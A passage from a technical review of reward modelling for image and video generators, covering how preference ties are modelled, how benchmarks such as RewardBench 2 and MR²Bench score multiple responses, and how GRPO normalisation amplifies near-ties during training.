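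$$e^{d} = \frac{k^2-2}{k} = \frac{23}{5}, \qquad d = \log 4.6 \approx 1.53$$

The model therefore has a built-in tie threshold that doesn't depend on any test labels. If k is 2 or less, a tie is never the single most likely verdict, because its probability is at most one third even when the two scores are equal.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the verdict that people gave:

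$$L = -\log P(\text{human verdict})$$

When a pair has a winner, the loss pushes the two scores apart. When the pair is a tie, it pulls them together with a strength equal to the difference between the two win probabilities, which is zero when the scores are equal and 0.28 when they differ by 1. The loss also pushes for wider margins on clear wins than ordinary Bradley-Terry training does. If the preferred response is already ahead by 1, the push to widen the gap is 0.65, compared with 0.27 under Bradley-Terry.

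### Davidson's alternative

Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970, making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}$$

Here ν plays the role of k. Setting ν to 2 also gives a tie a probability of 2/3 at equal scores, but the probability falls more slowly as the score difference grows. At a difference of 3 it is still 46%, compared with 19% in the Rao-Kupper model.

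The two formulas also differ in whether dropping ties is safe. In Davidson's model, the odds that the first response beats the second are eᵈ, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so dropping ties wastes data but doesn't distort the score differences. In the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties inflates the differences. With k = 5 and a true difference of 1, the first response wins 84% of the pairs that have a winner, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on those pairs would learn a difference of 1.64.

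Forcing annotators to pick a winner has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people who see no difference choose at random, so half the ties become wins for each side. They prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model then learns differences that are too small. With k = 5, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.58, and a true difference of 3 becomes 2.15. Neither distortion changes which response scores higher, so ties-excluded accuracy wouldn't reveal either one. But the size of the differences also affects a generator trained on the scores.

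Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of forced winners using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. They labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation in the tied pair the winner. Adding these tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula avoided this loss. This supports modelling ties explicitly, although a metric chose the ties and the experiment didn't train a separate reward model.

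### Training on ties that people reported

Liu, Ge and Zhu also had no human tie labels, so they used language models to add ties to an existing dataset. The video study by Liu and colleagues collected tie labels from people. Its 182,000 training comparisons cover 108,000 videos that 12 generators made from 16,000 prompts. Three annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The first used regression to predict the 1-to-5 scores annotators gave individual videos. The second used ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and the third used Bradley-Terry with ties. (Their printed formula, presumably because of a misprint, multiplies the wrong score by k when A wins, which would cap A's chance of winning at 20%.) The table gives accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench with human ties excluded, then included,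 using tie calibration for all three versions. The tie shares are the estimates from the previous section.

| Training | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.16 → 58.39 | 73.61 → 54.23 | 65.56 → 61.16 | 70.95 → 52.60 |
| Bradley-Terry | 72.58 → 61.22 | 77.10 → 52.33 | 73.50 → 59.43 | 71.62 → 53.06 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 73.39 → 61.50 | 76.31 → 60.52 | 72.40 → 64.64 | 72.12 → 53.55 |
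| Share of human ties | 17% | 47% | 59% | 26% |

Training on ties raised ties-included accuracy by 8.2 points on visual quality and 5.2 on motion, where ties are most common. It lowered ties-excluded accuracy by about one point on each. On motion, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model picked the right winner in 73.5% of decisive pairs, but with ties included it scored only 0.4 points above a model that calls every pair a tie. Its scores contained plenty of information about which video was better but almost none about whether people would see a difference. The version trained on ties beat the all-ties model by 5.6 points.

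Regression also beat ordinary Bradley-Terry training on these two qualities when ties were included, although it was worse at picking winners. One possible reason for the advantage with ties is that regression trains the model to give similar scores to two videos that humans scored the same.

On the overall labels, training on ties added only 0.3 points of ties-included accuracy. If exactly one of the two Bradley-Terry versions was right on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of that gain would be about 0.4 points, allowing for pairs that share a prompt. The gain seems to come from picking the preferred output more often. If neither version ever predicted a tie, the ordinary version would score about 60.4% and the version trained on ties about 61.1%, so predicting ties added 0.8 points for the ordinary version and 0.4 for the other. Liu and colleagues call the improvement in ties-included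 accuracy significant, which is fair for visual quality and motion but not for the overall labels or text alignment.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* doesn't compare generators trained with the different reward models, so its experiment doesn't show whether training a reward model on ties leads to better videos. The paper also warns that its final model, VideoReward, can still give high scores to videos that people find clearly worse.

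### Inferring ties from separate ratings

*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss, again with k = 5. Its reward model scores a video in the compressed form the generator works with, before it becomes pixels.

Here the researchers calculate ties from ratings instead of having annotators report them. Five professionals rate each video from 1 to 3 on text alignment, motion and visual quality, and the researchers combine the ratings with weights of 2, 2 and 1. They label a pair a tie if the totals differ by at most one point. If the other two ratings match, a video rated excellent on visual quality therefore ties with one rated acceptable, while a one-point advantage in motion is enough to win. The researchers discard a pair unless at least one video is acceptable on all three criteria, so two poor videos can't become a tie.

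Cheng and colleagues report these accuracies, again with human ties excluded and then included. (Their appendix appears to swap the two column headings, since the figures match their main results the other way round.)

| Training | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 85.92 → 71.89 | 76.71 → 56.38 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 86.63 → 72.24 | 78.44 → 59.85 |

When ties are included, the gain is 0.35 points on VideoGen-RewardBench and 3.5 on GenAI-Bench, which has about twice the share of ties. Some of the GenAI-Bench gain comes from recognising ties. Without tie verdicts, the ordinary version would have scored about 51.5% and the version with the changed loss about 52.7%. Tie verdicts added 4.8 and 7.1 points respectively. But Liu and colleagues gained only half a point on GenAI-Bench from the same change of loss, so the benefit seems to depend on the model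 and its training data.

Limiting the reward for wide score gaps on easy pairs made a much bigger difference. The model can widen the gap on an easy pair, such as a real video against a generated one, by learning superficial cues. Cheng and colleagues therefore stop rewarding a wider gap once it exceeds the typical gap on hard pairs. Without this limit, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench fell from 72.24% to 62.15%. Their formula for the complete training objective includes the limit but no term for ties, so it isn't clear how they combined the two.

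### Two good videos and two bad ones

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) argues that some ties should stay out of the training data. Its annotators see one video at a time and mark it "pass" or "fail" on a quality such as whether bodies look deformed. The researchers then pair the labeled videos, including videos from different prompts. A pass beats a fail, and two passes are a tie.

Two videos that both fail don't count as a tie, because one might show a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face. Labeling them a tie would train the reward model to ignore how severe a deformity is.

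Two videos that pass the same check can also differ in quality. Lian and colleagues suggest using such pairs as ties only if passing the check means that any remaining difference is negligible. "No visible deformity" could meet this condition, but "looks attractive" probably wouldn't, since one attractive video can be much more attractive than another.

Their loss for two passing videos counts the tie as half a win for each:

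$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. It is also the average loss from labelling the tie by coin toss, which Liu, Ge and Zhu show shrinks score differences. The shrinkage is intended here, although they treat it as a bias to correct. Pulling the scores of passing videos together reduces the extra reward a generator can get from any superficial feature that the reward model happens to score highly.

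Lian and colleagues tested this by training the same reward model design in three ways, then using each version to train the video generator HunyuanVideo. The ordinary Bradley-Terry version used only pairs with one pass and one fail. The version with their own loss used 350,000 of these pairs and 150,000 pairs of passes. The Bradley-Terry-with-ties version used all of that data plus 150,000 pairs of fails labelled as ties.

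| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Human fidelity of the videos | Motion score of the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.8426 | −0.0980 |
| Bradley-Terry, no ties | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties, passes and fails | 77.78% | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |
| Half-win loss, ties between passes only | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |

Human fidelity is a score from VBench2, an automatic benchmark for generated video, and the motion score comes from VideoReward. Using only ties between passes gave the best result on all three measures. It improved reward accuracy by half a point over the version that also used fails, but improved the generated videos more noticeably.

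Human fidelity is the average of three scores. The version that included fails did slightly better on anatomy, the score most closely related to deformity (0.9254 to 0.9164). The other version's higher average came from clothing (0.9231 to 0.8922) and especially from keeping a person's identity consistent (0.8601 to 0.7923). The experiment therefore doesn't show that ties between fails made the generator worse at drawing bodies.

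The comparison also changes both the data and the formula, so either could explain the difference. The version with fails uses the Rao-Kupper formula, and the version without them uses the half-win loss. Training with the Rao-Kupper formula on ties between passes only would separate the two effects. The evidence that ties between passes help is stronger, because Lian and colleagues repeated that comparison with a simpler reward model. Adding those ties raised human fidelity from 0.8666 to 0.8861.

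### Why the results need not conflict

Tie labels mean different things in the two video studies, so their results only appear to support opposite advice about ties between bad videos. Liu and colleagues keep every tie, and their reward model gets better at recognising ties. Lian and colleagues get worse results after adding ties between failed videos.

In the first study, annotators call two badly deformed videos a tie only after comparing the deformities and finding neither clearly worse. In the second study, nobody compares the two failed videos, so a pair with a bent finger in one video and a melting face in the other would get the same label as a pair with identical faults.

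The false ties matter most when the generator is weak. If it produces eight videos for a prompt and all eight fail, it can improve only if the reward model scores the milder failures higher. It learns nothing from a reward model that has learned to score all failures equally. Cheng and colleagues also infer ties from separate ratings, but they avoid this problem by discarding pairs of poor videos.

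Lian and colleagues had five annotators label a sample using both pass-or-fail labels and direct comparisons between videos. The annotators agreed less on the comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35) than on the pass-or-fail labels (0.49). Because pass-or-fail labels don't establish a tie, a developer who needs to identify ties may have to accept less consistent labels. One compromise would be to collect pass-or-fail labels for every video and ask for direct comparisons only between videos that failed.

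## Tests with more than two responses and several equally good ones

Training on ties should give equally good responses similar scores, but a single tied pair is not enough to determine how close those scores must be. If a reward model scores two equally good pictures 0.8 apart, that gap may be negligible, or it may be as large as the model's usual gap between a good picture and a bad one. A tester who has only pairs must therefore use other pairs to set the tie threshold. A model can also pass by luck, since it will sometimes give two responses similar scores by chance.

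A prompt with many right answers helps with both problems. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The gap in score between right and wrong answers gives a scale, and the differences among right answers should be small compared with it. A reward model is also less likely to pass by luck, because seven right answers make 21 pairs, and the two answers in every pair must have similar scores.

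### How RewardBench 2 scores its Ties prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-only successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. In the sixth, called Ties, prompts have several equally good responses. The researchers wrote the 102 Ties prompts by hand, with some help from AI models. Each can have more than 20 responses, according to the code's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

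The reward model first scores every response separately. The tester then checks two conditions for each prompt, where R is the set of scores for right answers and W the set for wrong ones:

$$\text{accuracy:}\quad \min R > \max W$$

$$\text{margin:}\quad \min R - \max W > \max R - \min R$$

The first condition requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. The second requires the gap between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones. (The paper describes the second condition in words. Measuring the gap from the highest right answer instead of the lowest would make the two conditions equivalent, so the formula uses the lowest.)

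The final score is a weighted combination of the two results, but the paper doesn't give the weights. Any prompt that meets the margin condition also meets the accuracy condition, so if the score is a plain weighted average, it must lie between the share of prompts that meet the margin condition and the share that meet the accuracy condition.

In this invented example, two reward models score three right answers and two wrong ones:

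| Answer | Right? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | Yes | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Indigo | Yes | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Brown | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Loud | No | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gap between right and wrong | | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Spread among right answers | | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Both models are perfectly accurate and would rank all six pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly in an ordinary pairwise test. But Model 1 fails the margin condition because its spread of 2.4 is larger than its gap of 0.5. It gets only the weight given to accuracy, which would be half a point if the weights were equal.

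Model 1's fault would do no harm in best-of-N selection. In training, however, a generator would gain 0.5 by replacing "brown" with "indigo" and 2.4 by replacing "indigo" with "red", so it would mostly learn to say "red". Malik and colleagues want training to push the generator more strongly towards correct answers than towards less variety among them.

A model meets the margin condition exactly when there is a tie threshold at which every pair of right answers ties and every right answer still beats every wrong one. Any threshold between 0.3 and 2.6 works for Model 2, but none works for Model 1, because a threshold wide enough to tie "red" with "indigo" also ties "indigo" with "brown". The test avoids the problems of tie calibration because the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, and doubling all of a model's scores doesn't change the result. It is lenient in that a model can pass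 even if different prompts need different thresholds.

The result still depends on which answers the tester includes. "Pink" is a wrong answer that is harder to reject than "loud", so including it would probably narrow the gap. Adding more right answers can widen the spread but not narrow it.

### Which models do well on Ties

These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues report. The middle column is calculated from their scores for the five other domains.

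| Model | Type | Mean of the other five domains | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | Judge | 78.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | Judge | 80.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | Scalar | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 77.0 | 67.2 |

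With only 102 prompts, the standard error of a score near 80% is up to four points, so the scores in the middle of the table are too close to rank. The 16-point gap between the two Claude models is much larger than the standard error.

Generative judges may have an advantage on this subset. Because there are so many responses to compare, they rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and if a judge gives every right answer a 10, its scores for right answers have no spread. Such coarse ratings do no harm here because the right answers don't differ in ways that matter. The advantage disappears if a wrong answer also gets a 10.

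Scalar models can do well too, even without ties in their training data. Malik and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on two collections of preference pairs. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, their best models scored 62.4% on Ties with one collection, 56.0% with the other and 87.6% with both. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding scores were 69.1%, 71.1% and 76.4%. More varied pairs seem to help, but much more for Qwen than for Llama, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

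### Leaving Ties out

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop written instructions for judges and leave out the Ties subset when reporting results. The other five domains hold 1,763 of the 1,865 prompts. Their judges select a single best response, so the method doesn't suit prompts with many right answers. They also set aside 100 prompts per domain for developing the instructions, which would have left two Ties prompts for testing.

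Leaving out the Ties domain has a large effect because the benchmark's overall score is a macro average over six domains, so Ties makes up a sixth of the score with only 5% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 76.5% to 75.4% with Ties included but trails it by 75.0% to 77.0% without Ties. The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 rises from sixth to third when Ties is left out.

### Ranking responses about images and videos

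*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces two benchmarks for multimodal models with more than two responses per prompt. The responses in both are text about an image or a video.

MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts based on real users' conversations with a vision-language model, divided equally among questions about images, visual reasoning and safety. Eight models answered each prompt, and annotators ranked all eight answers. The main test uses four of the eight, chosen at random, and measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the one annotators ranked highest.

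MR²Bench-Video starts from pairwise judgements instead. For 497 questions about videos, 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between answers from 19 models, with ties allowed. Nineteen answers make 171 pairs per question, so each pair got only about 1.1 judgements on average. The researchers turned these judgements into a ranking for each question. On the 495 questions that remained after filtering, they again tested whether reward models could pick the best of four answers.

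### What the cleaning does to cycles and ties

Judgements of pairs don't always form a ranking. If one worker prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, the result is a cycle with no best answer. Yang and colleagues remove cycles with a method designed for language-model judges, from *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024). Cycles are common with those judges too. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the preference graphs for one set of coding problems contained them.

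The method treats each answer as a point and each preference as an arrow. It merges the annotators' arrows into one graph per question, then deletes arrows until no cycles remain. For MR²Bench-Video, this reduced the number of arrows by 22%, from 57,998 to 45,036. The method then sorts the answers into a line so that every remaining arrow points the same way.

The theory behind the method assumes that one true ranking exists and that each annotator's graph is a copy of it with random errors. But cycles can also come from ties. If three answers are equally good and annotators choose between each pair by coin toss, a quarter of the resulting graphs will be cycles. Deleting one arrow from such a cycle produces a strict ranking of three equal answers. Differences in taste can also produce cycles when annotators' choices are combined, even if every annotator is consistent.

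Yang and colleagues don't explain what happens to the pairs that workers called ties, but a strict ranking can't represent ties. The remaining preferences cover at most about 91 of the 171 pairs per question, and the sort has to order the other pairs through chains of these preferences. Where no chain connects two answers, either order is possible, so the "best" answer can be an arbitrary choice between two good ones.

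Ranking eight answers about an image raises the same problem, even without any cleaning. Suppose that on 40% of prompts, two answers are equally good and better than the rest, and annotators order them arbitrarily. A perfect judge would score 80% on average, because it would match the annotators on the other 60% of prompts and on half of the tied ones. This might help explain why every model in the paper's breakdown scored lower on questions about images than on safety, since several models can give the same right answer to a simple question.

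### Scores for choosing the best of four

Random guessing scores 25% on both benchmarks. The last row is the 4-billion-parameter scalar model that Yang and colleagues trained.

| Model | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| InternVL3 78B | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.8 | 49.9 |
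| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 44.9 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | 62.5 | 50.7 |

Yang and colleagues claim the best results on all six benchmarks they tested, including these two. Their model has the highest average in their main comparison, but GPT-5 scores far higher on images, and Gemini 3 Flash, which appears only in an appendix, scores slightly higher on video. The leading video scores are too close to rank, since their model beats GPT-5 by three questions out of 495.

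GPT-5's lead on images might come partly from favouring its own answers, because it was a judge and also wrote one of the eight answers to each prompt. Malik and colleagues found that scalar reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. Repeating the test without GPT-5's answers would show how much of the lead remains.

The paper takes the low video scores as a sign that judging answers about video is still hard. The test format also lowers the scores. Molmo2-4B orders 77.4% of the video pairs correctly, but it must get three comparisons right to choose the best of four responses. If its errors were independent, it would succeed 0.774³ = 46% of the time, close to the 50.7% it scored. Arbitrary labels probably account for some of the remaining errors.

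Scores also depend on the test procedure. Most of the judges in the table compared the four answers in all six possible pairs and chose the one with the most wins. Presenting all four answers at once lowered R1-Reward's image score from 58.8% to 40.0% but raised Qwen3-VL 32B's from 60.8% to 67.5%.

Four-way tests can also favour a different model from pairwise ones. Yang and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen3-VL 4B, one that scored each response separately and one that read all the responses together before scoring them. The separate scorer was 2 to 4 points better on three pairwise image benchmarks, but the joint scorer was 9 points better on MR²Bench-Image and 7 points better on MR²Bench-Video. However, the joint scorer's training loss requires one best response in each group, so like the Bradley-Terry loss it doesn't allow for ties.

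### Guessing levels and information per prompt

Adding responses lowers the score expected from guessing and lets each label carry more information. Each label can carry at most log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of possible labels, and it reaches that limit only when all the labels are equally likely.

| Test | Possible labels | Chance of guessing correctly | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, one winner | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
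| Two responses, ties allowed | 3 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Best of four | 4 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Three right answers among five | 10 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.2% | 4.6 |
| Full ranking of eight | 40,320 | 0.0025% | 15.3 |

A strict ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons but only 4.6 bits of information, because some comparisons follow from the others. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings from 24 to 75, so a strict ranking leaves out many judgements that people could make.

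Models are easier to tell apart when random guessing scores lower. Suppose one model can identify the best response for 50% of prompts, another can for 60%, and both pick at random on the rest. They score 75% and 80% with two responses per prompt, but 62.5% and 70% with four. A two-way test would need about 1.8 times as many prompts to separate them equally well. But a four-way test has twice as many responses per prompt, so people have to read about the same number of responses in total. Four-way tests may do less well than this in practice, since identifying the best of four responses is harder than identifying the better of two.

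In best-of-four tests, a judge may give the right response and one or more others the same top rating. RewardBench 2 then gives the judge half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which extends the half-credit rule for pairs. These fractional scores make up about 2% of the individual results listed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*.

### Several right answers in a multimodal test

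MR²Bench has several responses per prompt, but only one counts as best. Yang and colleagues discuss four earlier multimodal benchmarks and describe them all as pairwise. Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, also consists of pairs. None of these benchmarks tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to several right answers.

The scoring rule of the Ties subset would work for images without changes, but equally good images are harder to make than equally good text answers. Two pictures of a rainbow colour can differ in sharpness or composition, and a reward model may reasonably score them differently. One solution is to edit a single picture. For the prompt "a cat asleep in the basket of a bicycle", a tester could recolour the bicycle red, green and blue to make three right answers, then move the cat or remove the basket to make wrong ones. Annotators would still need to confirm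 that the three colours look equally good.

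## Whether benchmark agreement predicts useful rewards

A developer who picks a reward model from a leaderboard assumes that a higher score means better results in use. Researchers test this assumption by using several reward models, measuring the quality of the resulting outputs, and correlating that quality with the benchmark scores. The assumption holds fairly well for best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, the evidence is weaker and ties matter much more.

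### Selecting the best of several outputs

Hu and colleagues tested seven generative judges on four outside benchmarks, one for each task in Multimodal RewardBench 2: GenAI-Bench for text-to-image (a different benchmark from the one with video pairs), GEdit-Bench for editing, ISG-Bench for interleaved responses and EMMA for reasoning. On each benchmark, a strong generator and a weaker one produced eight responses per prompt. Each judge picked one response by knockout tournament, and the benchmark's own metric scored it. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 45% on EMMA.

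The benchmark scores had correlations above 0.8 with these results for all eight combinations of test and generator. To avoid false agreement, Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges, because tests often use those models for scoring, and removed the benchmark pairs that came from ISG-Bench. But each correlation is based on only seven judges, and with so few points, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. The same seven judges appear in all eight correlations, so the correlations aren't independent.

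As with the correlations between splits, general model strength could explain much of the agreement. GPT-5 can pick the right answer to an EMMA problem by solving the problem itself, so a test of problem-solving might predict its results as well as a test of judging does. A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains after allowing for such a shared cause:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

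Here x is the benchmark score, y the result in use and z general strength. If x and y correlate at 0.85 and each correlates with z at 0.9, the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is 0.21. The benchmark can still help a developer choose among seven very different judges, but it may not help much in choosing between two of similar strength.

Chan and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 within the distribution of their Omni-RewardBench and 0.72 outside it. The squared correlations are 0.88 and 0.52, so the benchmark accounts for much less of the variation outside that distribution. The confidence intervals for the two correlations would overlap widely with seven models but not at all with a hundred, so the strength of the evidence for a drop depends on the number of models.

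The largest study of selection covers only text. Malik and colleagues used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers per prompt on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had 113 reward models choose among the answers. The reward models' average results across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Many of the models share a base model or training data, so there are fewer than 113 independent cases, but the evidence is still much stronger than seven judges can provide.

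The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 predicted these results less well. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tests requires the skill that Ties measures. Another reason is that best-of-N selection gains nothing when equally correct answers get similar scores.

Smaller text studies compare too few reward models to establish much. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results for its own scores and 0.633 for RewardBench 2. It calls PRMB the more reliable predictor because only PRMB's correlation is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.036, against 0.067). The p-values imply nine reward models, far too few to distinguish 0.700 from 0.633. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, values that suggest a ranking of six models. The same selection comparison looks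 much stronger on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking, where it scores 0.92.

| Benchmark | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Best of 8 | 7 | Above 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.97 (at 0.8) |
| RewardBench 2 (text) | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PRMB (text) | Best of N | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
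| Personalized RewardBench (text) | Best of N | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench (text) | Training | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

### Training a generator

In best-of-N selection, the reward model ranks ordinary outputs that resemble those in a benchmark. During training, the generator changes in response to the scores, so the reward model soon has to score kinds of outputs that no benchmark contains.

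Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine text tests before training. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results. Those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similar results to each other, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation reached.

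The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when it came from a different starting model than the generator or had been trained on a different set of prompts, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They also report the best checkpoint from each run, so a reward model that ruined the generator later in training could still look good.

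Other text studies reach similar conclusions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful as a rough guide, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results after training. How easily the generator could exploit the reward model mattered more. The generator learned to write longer answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the correlation with training results, but the correlation could still be weak.

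*R-Align* (2026) tested generative judges and found a correlation of only 0.366 between their accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and training results. The correlation rose to 0.947 when the score also included a check of the judges' reasoning. The first correlation is low partly because the judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of such a score would be 1.4 points, so much of the variation could be noise. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that a judge with 55% accuracy would train a generator just as well.

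### How a near-tie becomes a full-sized signal

Developers often train image generators with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then turns each reward into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training makes that output more or less likely. *TikArt* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, gives the usual formula:

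$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

R_i is the reward of output i, μ is the group's mean reward, G is the number of outputs, σ is the population standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a group has two equally good images, and the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The mean is 0.50, so the differences from it are +0.01 and −0.01, and the standard deviation is also 0.01. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation, leaving out ε, gives advantages of +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, this division keeps only the sign of the difference. An exact tie gives zero advantage, but scalar reward models almost never produce exact ties.

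If the small score differences between equally good images were random, their effects would mostly cancel over many groups and only make training noisier, but a consistent preference is worse. Suppose eight images of the cat in the bicycle basket are equally good, but four have warmer light and score 0.51 while the others score 0.49. Training then favours warm light as strongly as it would favour including the cat if four of the images had left it out.

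The effect is much smaller when a group also contains a real difference in quality. Suppose two images show the cat and score 0.51 and 0.49, while two others lack it and score 0.11 and 0.09. The advantages are about 1.05, 0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. The warm light now changes the advantage by 0.1 instead of 2, because the missing cat accounts for most of the standard deviation. Spurious differences should therefore do the most damage once the generator gets nearly every image right, which often happens later in training.

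### Measurements on image generators

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. When HPSv2 supplied the rewards, its scores kept rising, but the images became harsh and oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images more gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with the explanation, although comparing two reward models can't rule out other causes.

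Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. Wang and colleagues tried this with a generative judge, UnifiedReward-Think, and with win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. These are the results on two tests of how well images follow their prompts:

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
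| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rate from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Most of the measured gain on UniGenBench came from the judge. Switching to relative comparisons with the reward model unchanged added only 0.7 points, while replacing the scores with the judge's own comparisons added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the switch to relative comparisons is the main stabilising factor, and that switch alone did visibly reduce the dark drift.

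They also argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than scores do. That can't be the whole explanation, because their method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall spread. Win rates do limit outliers. If one image scores slightly above seven equal ones, scores give it an advantage of 2.65, whereas win rates give the top image in a strict ranking of eight an advantage of 1.53.

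Win rates don't solve the problem of ties, because the judge has no tie option. If it ranks eight equally good images consistently, their advantages still run from −1.53 to +1.53. Counting a tie as half a win would give all eight a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. But if the judge called 27 of the 28 pairs ties and picked a winner in the last one, the two images in that pair would get advantages of +2 and −2. So a tie option works properly only if the algorithm also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation.

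Wang and colleagues tested the method's robustness by reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals partly cancel out, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when the judge consistently prefers, say, saturated colours.

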